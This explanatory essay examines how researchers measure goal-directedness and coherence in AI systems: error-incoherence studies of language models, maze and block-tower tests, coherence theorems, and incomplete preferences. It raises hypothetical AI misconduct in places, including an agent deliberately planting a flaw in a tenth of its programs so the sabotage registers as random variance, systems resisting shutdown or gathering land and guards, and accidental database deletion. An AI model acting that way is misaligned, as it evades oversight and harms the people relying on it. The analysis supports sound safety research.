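For multiple-choice questions, the paper mainly uses a version based on the log probabilities a model gives the options, and it reports similar patterns with squared errors. For programming tasks, it records which tests a program passes in each run.

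The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of a model's error when the model reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also split the runs on each science question at the median length. The longer runs had higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. The same was true of software repairs when they split the runs by number of actions.

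Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but these results were very noisy. In a separate experiment, researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance.

Averaging several runs lowers variance without changing bias. For the model in the third row of the table, averaging four runs cuts the variance to 0.18 and error-incoherence to 27%. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has already deleted a file usually can't average over other attempts.

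### What the split leaves out

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence can be high even when a model makes hardly any errors. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of a millionth has an error-incoherence above 99.9%, yet it almost always does what it aims to do. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

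A related problem affects the last row of the table, where the model makes the same mistake whenever it fails but has an error-incoherence of 90% because it fails in only a tenth of runs. If an agent deliberately planted the same flaw in one program out of ten, most of its error would likewise count as variance, even though every failure served the same goal. By contrast, a model that always answers nine questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to the tenth has the same accuracy but an error-incoherence of 0.

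RobertM also points out that consistent errors can come from a lack of ability. The smallest networks in the imitation experiment missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the path, so their errors weren't evidence of a different goal. Before treating bias as evidence of a wrong goal, an investigator would need to measure the skills the task requires, as Everitt and his co-authors did.

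A reply on the paper's behalf conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word for what the paper measures, and that some of the writing overstated the implications for AI alignment. The reply suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about long reasoning. A long argument can make more options seem plausible than a short one can, so longer runs might produce more varied answers because of the questions rather than the models. Splitting each question's runs at the median length doesn't rule this out.

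The paper's test of reasoning budgets also suggests that reasoning length is not the cause. With a larger budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model reasons for longer when it is already uncertain and would give varied answers anyway. But the companies don't publish how these budgets work, so the test may have changed more than the length of the reasoning.

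Variance can also have several causes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes an agent that loses track of its instructions, one that doesn't look for information it needs, and one whose values are wrong for the situation. To tell these apart, it proposes repeating the instructions just before the decision, then offering a way to ask for more information. Failures that remain after both changes would suggest a problem with the agent's values. The post predicts that most failures would disappear, but it reports no results. Gemini 1.5 Pro's single measurement of each block seems to fit the second failure mode, except that the model had noticed it needed more information.

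The split requires a correct answer to measure errors against, so it is hard to apply to open-ended tasks or hidden goals. Hägele and colleagues also believe their tasks had well-chosen objectives. They expect bias to dominate if developers train a capable model on the wrong objective, because the model will get better at pursuing that objective.

### Repeats, changes and longer tasks

One successful run is weak evidence of how often an agent succeeds. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Ten successes in ten runs exclude rates below 74%, and 30 in 30 exclude rates below 90%. But if the task never changes, an agent could also get a perfect record by repeating a fixed sequence of moves.

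Changing the environment helps most when the investigator knows how an agent with the goal should respond to each change. Rotating a maze shouldn't affect how often an agent reaches the exit, but removing a locked door should stop it from fetching the key. Rotation didn't affect how often GPT-OSS-20B reached the exit, and the model left the key behind in 83% of runs without the locked door. Tests using only mazes with locked doors could not have shown whether it fetched the key in order to open the door.

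Longer tasks show whether an agent corrects its errors. If each move is right 98% of the time, the chance of 50 right moves in a row is 36%. An agent that follows a memorised route will usually fail, while one that notices a wrong turn can go back and arrive a few steps late. The investigator can also introduce errors. In the block-building tasks with disturbances, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, so a plan of ten actions had an 11% chance of being carried out without any replacements.

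Everitt and colleagues tested persistence by asking models to build a tower of 15 blocks that fell down when it reached a certain height. Except among the Gemini models, those more inclined to rebuild it also had higher goal-directedness scores. However, a model that keeps measuring a block may be making a deliberate effort, or it may be stuck repeating an action because it has already done it several times. To find out which, an investigator could tell the model the block's exact height partway through and see whether it stops measuring.

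## What a measurement implies for arguments about AI risk

People who worry about advanced AI often expect capable systems to act like agents with goals. Such a system would make plans, gather resources and resist being switched off, because it couldn't reach its goal once it was off. Other people think useful systems could lack goals. Proposals for "tool AI" describe systems that answer questions or suggest plans and leave people to act on them, as a route planner does. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019) discusses other alternatives, including a collection of AI services that each do a limited job, and "corrigible" systems, which people can correct or switch off.

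### The argument from coherence

One well-known argument would settle this dispute in favour of the first group:

1. An agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will maximise expected utility.
4. Agents that maximise expected utility are dangerous unless people get their utility function almost exactly right.
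5. So sufficiently capable AI systems are dangerous by default.

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The standard example is a money pump, which exploits cyclic preferences like those AI Impacts describes. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple, and will pay $1 to swap any fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and $10. A trader gives it a quince for the apple and $1, then a pear for the quince and $1, then the original apple for the pear and $1. The agent now has the same apple but only $7, and after two more rounds it has $1.

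If the argument worked, a high coherence score would be a warning sign in any capable system, and a low score would suggest that the system was still too weak to worry about. But Shah objects to the step in premise 4 from utility functions to danger, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that premise 1 is false.

### Having a utility function and having a goal

Since every policy maximises some utility function, premise 3 leaves open what a capable system will do. If premise 4 were true of all maximisers, it would be true of the twitching robot too. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah describes a utility function that gives each possible history a value of 0 or 1, and by mistake gives a 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. Nothing terrible follows from this error. People who fear slightly wrong utility functions are thinking of a much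 narrower class, in which the error concerns something important and the system works hard to bring about the result. Shah therefore thinks that the dangerous property is having goals, and that arguments about risk should start from there.

He makes the same point about the classic case for instrumental convergence, *The Basic AI Drives* by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. That paper defines an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world, and derives expected utility maximisation and the familiar subgoals from that assumption. Because the paper assumes goals from the start, it can't be used to show that an intelligent system must have them.

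Shah thinks a system could in principle be intelligent without being goal-directed. It might predict the future very accurately and know how to change it, while its predictions had no influence on its actions. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but that is a fact about people, and he treats whether they will build goal-directed systems as a separate question. One obvious reason to expect that they will is that people have goals and want help with them. The language models in the maze and block-building tests were already set to work towards assigned goals over many steps, so people already seem to be building goal-directed systems for short tasks. Whether they will also build systems with lasting goals of their own is harder to say.

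In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez tried to restore part of the link between utility and goals by proposing that a system is goal-directed if the best or shortest way to predict it is to model it as maximising expected utility. This excludes the twitching robot, which can be described more briefly without a goal. He expects most systems that pass this test to seek computing power and try to survive, because an observer would often predict such a system by imagining what they themselves would do if they had its goal.

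Shah replied that this proves too much. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, but that doesn't mean it will take over the world. A defender of the definition answered that it was also meant to cover mice, which behave like agents but aren't dangerous, and suggested that a system is more dangerous when the best model of it describes a more powerful optimiser. Another commenter objected that, to find out whether a proposed AI system is best modelled as a maximiser, investigators have to work out how it would behave, and by then they could probably tell directly whether it would deceive people.

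### Pressure towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour but argues that it is still relevant. If incoherent systems tend to change, some kinds of behaviour become more likely than others.

One of her examples is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. An observer could call this coherent by supposing that the program likes agreeing to things. But if the program actually wants the user to have a good membership and more money, it is wasting $52 a year by its own standards and has a reason to change.

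Grace's argument therefore depends on what goes on inside a system. She compares two parked cars. The couple in the first car are sitting there because they enjoy it. The couple in the second can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and will probably drive off once they resolve the conflict.

She expects coherence to arrive in three ways: agents may revise their own preferences, designers or selection may favour coherent agents, and coherent agents may outcompete others. In each case she expects the resulting preferences to resemble the earlier ones. Suppose an agent sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes trades fifteen blue ones for a red, losing five blue balls whenever it does both. It is likely to settle on a rate of about twelve blue balls per red one, and very unlikely to develop a taste for one particular sequence of trades. It then wastes fewer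 balls and so pursues them more effectively, which is why becoming more coherent usually makes an agent more goal-directed.

Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Grace points out that people still give the answers Allais described after hundreds of thousands of years. According to AI Impacts, an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, the likely loss is large enough to matter, it can change its preferences, and the prospect of the loss motivates it to do so. The agent with the fruit might not meet the last condition. It could conclude that losing $3 was fine, since each of the three swaps was worth $1 to it.

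In the comments on Grace's essay, she and Shah found that they mostly agreed. She distinguished weakly having goals, which means being drawn towards some outcomes at least sometimes, from strongly having them, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that coherence could push a system from weakly to strongly having goals, though neither knew how strong that push would be. He objected to the earlier step, from being intelligent to weakly having goals. In 2021 he thought it was questionable at best whether GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, cared about anything.

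Ngo objected that nobody knows what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility. He compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when they reach zero. Health points clearly have something to do with health, and somebody could prove theorems about them, but a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points would get nowhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, replied that a proof that doctors should allocate care by health points would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that such a number might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but said it would not help them understand livers.

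A coherence score may help an investigator forecast a system's choices without explaining what produces them. But forecasts aren't enough to test Grace's claim. She says the pressure depends on a system's internal preferences, and an investigator who infers those preferences from behaviour can't then check whether the behaviour conflicts with them. Studies of language models don't settle the matter either. Mazeika and his co-authors found that more capable models gave more coherent answers, which fits Grace's prediction, but this could also be because those models understood the questions better.

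### Incomplete preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) disputes premise 1 by checking the theorems people cite for it. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects four axioms with expected utility and doesn't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem does conclude that undominated policies maximise expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

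Completeness is therefore the assumption to examine. An agent with a gap in its preferences, like the planner who couldn't rank literacy against longer lives, can't be represented as maximising expected utility. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that such gaps are very common in ordinary life.

A trader can sometimes exploit that planner. Suppose the planner holds a reading programme for three people, and the trader offers the health programme in exchange. The planner has no preference between the two, so they may accept. The trader then offers a reading programme for two people in exchange for the health programme, and again the planner may accept. After both trades, the planner has a reading programme for two people instead of three. If they toss a coin whenever they lack a preference, they accept both trades a quarter of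 the time.

But the planner's preferences don't require them to make both swaps. Thornley suggests avoiding the loss by never choosing an option that you rank below one you have already turned down. Under this policy, a planner who has given up three readers for the health programme refuses to swap it for two readers. They don't prefer two readers to the health programme, so they give up nothing they prefer by refusing.

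This policy never makes an agent that foresees its choices act against its preferences. Suppose the policy forbids option P because the agent earlier turned down a better option, X. The agent must then take the only other option, Q, which it ranks below P. Since P is worse than X, Q is too, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have taken X.

The proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Without foresight, the planner might give up three readers, unexpectedly lose the health programme, and have to choose between two readers and one. Thornley blames such a loss on the agent's lack of knowledge rather than its preferences. This seems fair, since an agent with complete preferences could have the same bad luck.

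Incomplete preferences also weaken the case for the other axioms. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences, so they don't apply to an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

Shah disputed the title by proving a small theorem about an agent that puts a price on every move from one possible world to another. If the agent would pay $1 to go from the first world to the second and $1 to go from the second to the third, it must demand at least $2 to go from the third back to the first, or somebody could take its money by leading it around the cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but said that it only rules out cycles, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The theorem also assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every pair of worlds. By the end they agreed about the mathematics,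 and Shah thought that doubting completeness was much the same as his own point that nothing in the theorems requires an agent to have preferences.

A more substantial reply is that the planner with this policy looks, from outside, like someone with complete preferences. They gave up three readers for the health programme and then refused to swap it for two readers, as a planner who ranked the health programme highest would do. But an investigator can repeat the test with a planner who has no history. If that planner begins with the health programme, they may swap it for two readers, because they haven't turned down anything better than two readers. No single ranking that puts three readers above two fits both records, even if it allows ties. A test that treats each choice separately would therefore find a contradiction, even though the planner never loses anything by following the policy.

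Researchers also dispute whether gaps last. Thornley has proposed using them to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. A gap between staying on and being off would suit this purpose better than indifference, because it can survive small inducements. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents with gaps end up playing dominated strategies, but *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives theorems to the contrary. A critic of that paper replied that under its decision rule the gaps close at the first moment, when the agent settles how it will choose later. If so, the agent avoids dominated strategies but may lose the gaps that were supposed to make it safe.

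Chance adds another difficulty. Suppose an agent has a gap between a Fabergé egg and its lost wedding album: it prefers neither, and adding a dollar to one wouldn't change that. A coin toss decides which item goes in the left box and which in the right, and then $1 is added to the left box. However the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the boxes' contents, so it seems free to take either. Yet each box has the same even chance of holding the egg or the album, and the left box also has a dollar. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that rationality requires the agent to prefer the left box. Philosophers still disagree about this, so they also disagree about which choices should count against an agent with gaps.

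Thornley's argument seems to succeed against premise 1 as stated. It shows only that avoiding losses won't by itself remove gaps in an agent's preferences, not that capable AI systems will have incomplete preferences.

### When maximisers accept something worse

*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, a post from April 2026, examines the converse question of whether maximising expected utility guarantees that an agent will avoid dominated choices. It uses the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences.

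Savage's framework allows an event with probability 1/2 to consist of infinitely many cases that each have probability zero. Suppose one option pays $10 whatever happens. Another pays $11 in the first of these cases, $10.50 in the second, about $10.33 in the third and so on, and $10 if the event doesn't occur. The second option has a 1/2 chance of paying more than the first and never pays less.

Now suppose utility equals the number of dollars. The first thousand cases together have probability zero, so they add nothing to the expected utility. In the later cases the gain is less than a tenth of a cent, so the expected gain is less than a twentieth of a cent. Repeating this with the first million or billion cases shrinks the upper bound on the expected gain towards zero. The two options therefore have the same expected utility, and the agent is indifferent between them.

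The post presents this result as a further gap in the case for expected utility. It is a gap in the claim that maximisers never accept a dominated option, but it doesn't affect premise 1, which is about agents that don't maximise. The result also requires infinitely many cases and infinitely many different payoffs, and the post acknowledges that the usual rule that probabilities add up over infinite lists removes the problem. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 paper on the same kind of result, calls it conditional and lists other assumptions that would block it, such as restricting the possible consequences or adding dominance as an axiom. A computer with finite memory can distinguish only finitely many payoffs, so the result gives little reason to expect odd behaviour from an AI system.

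A more practical objection to premise 4 is that a maximiser can be both useful and restrained. For example, suppose one trading program maximises profit, and a second program copies the first whenever the first's next trade is legal and otherwise does nothing. The second program maximises a utility function that gives 1 for following this rule and 0 for breaking it. It is perfectly coherent over histories that record actions, and it makes money, but it makes no illegal trades. Similarly, a chess program that considers only legal moves can play far better than any person without trying to distract its opponent.

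These examples refute the claim that decision theory alone makes every capable maximiser dangerous. They are weaker evidence about which maximisers people will build. Developers have to train the profit-seeking program before they can copy it, and training it may be dangerous if it is very capable. Results are also easier to score than conduct. A trading firm learns its profits every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. But most customers don't want a program that breaks the law on their behalf, so developers have a commercial reason to add limits. That reason is weaker if developers are racing each other or give their systems very broad tasks.

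### Reading a score

Bales suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that a formal model of how an AI system decides sometimes matters less than what goals, if any, the system is likely to develop. The same is true of coherence measurements, because two systems with equal scores can pose very different risks if their goals differ.

Suppose a cleaning robot gets a near-perfect score for ending each day at its charging dock. Its goal is trivial, it reaches the goal quickly, and it can't do much else, so the score is no cause for alarm. A trivial goal is less reassuring in a more capable system. If a powerful system's only goal is for one house to be standing in a hundred years, it might start with a 99% chance of success and raise this to 99.9% by acquiring land, money and guards. It would have no reason to stop there. An investigator needs to know whether the goal has a natural end, like Gallow's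 errand to deliver a quart of milk, and whether the system treats using resources as a drawback. They could find out by offering it extra resources at a small price once the task is essentially finished.

High coherence about something far-reaching, such as who controls a country's resources over the next century, is more worrying. Turner's result and Tarsney's suggest that many such goals would favour gaining power, at least for a system with a good chance of getting it. Even so, the score can leave out whether the system wants what people want. For example, the original form of maximum entropy goal-directedness doesn't distinguish protecting people's health from damaging it. The score may also describe only what the system says, as with Zhou and Ackerman's models, whose stated preferences made no reliable difference to their work. Before treating such a system as dangerous, an investigator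 should check whether it gives anything up for the outcome it says it prefers, whether it still does so in other roles and with other prompts, and whether it has the skill and access to succeed.

A capable system with low coherence isn't necessarily safe, because it may cause accidents instead of pursuing a plan. If an agent deletes the wrong database in one run out of a hundred, with no goal behind it, a company that runs it 10,000 times will lose about a hundred databases. A low score does make a long campaign against people less likely, but only if the inconsistency affects the choices such a campaign would need. It might not, since the planner with gaps fails a test of completeness and still wastes nothing, and people who contradict themselves about Allais's gambles can run companies and armies. The investigator should therefore look at where the contradictions occur and how much is at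 stake in them, and repeat the test after further training, since Grace's argument suggests that conflicting preferences may not last.

The score may also be low because the investigator measured the wrong variables, as with the robot that goes to whichever room its owner names. Such a score is no evidence of safety. A low score is more reassuring when the test is more likely to detect a goal that exists. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a system has a far-reaching goal, and the test never finds one where none exists. If the test detects such goals 90% of the time, a low score reduces the probability to about 4%. If it detects them only 40% of the time, because nobody is sure which variables matter, the probability is still about 20%. An investigator can estimate the detection rate by training agents to pursue known goals and having colleagues who don't know the goals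 run the test.
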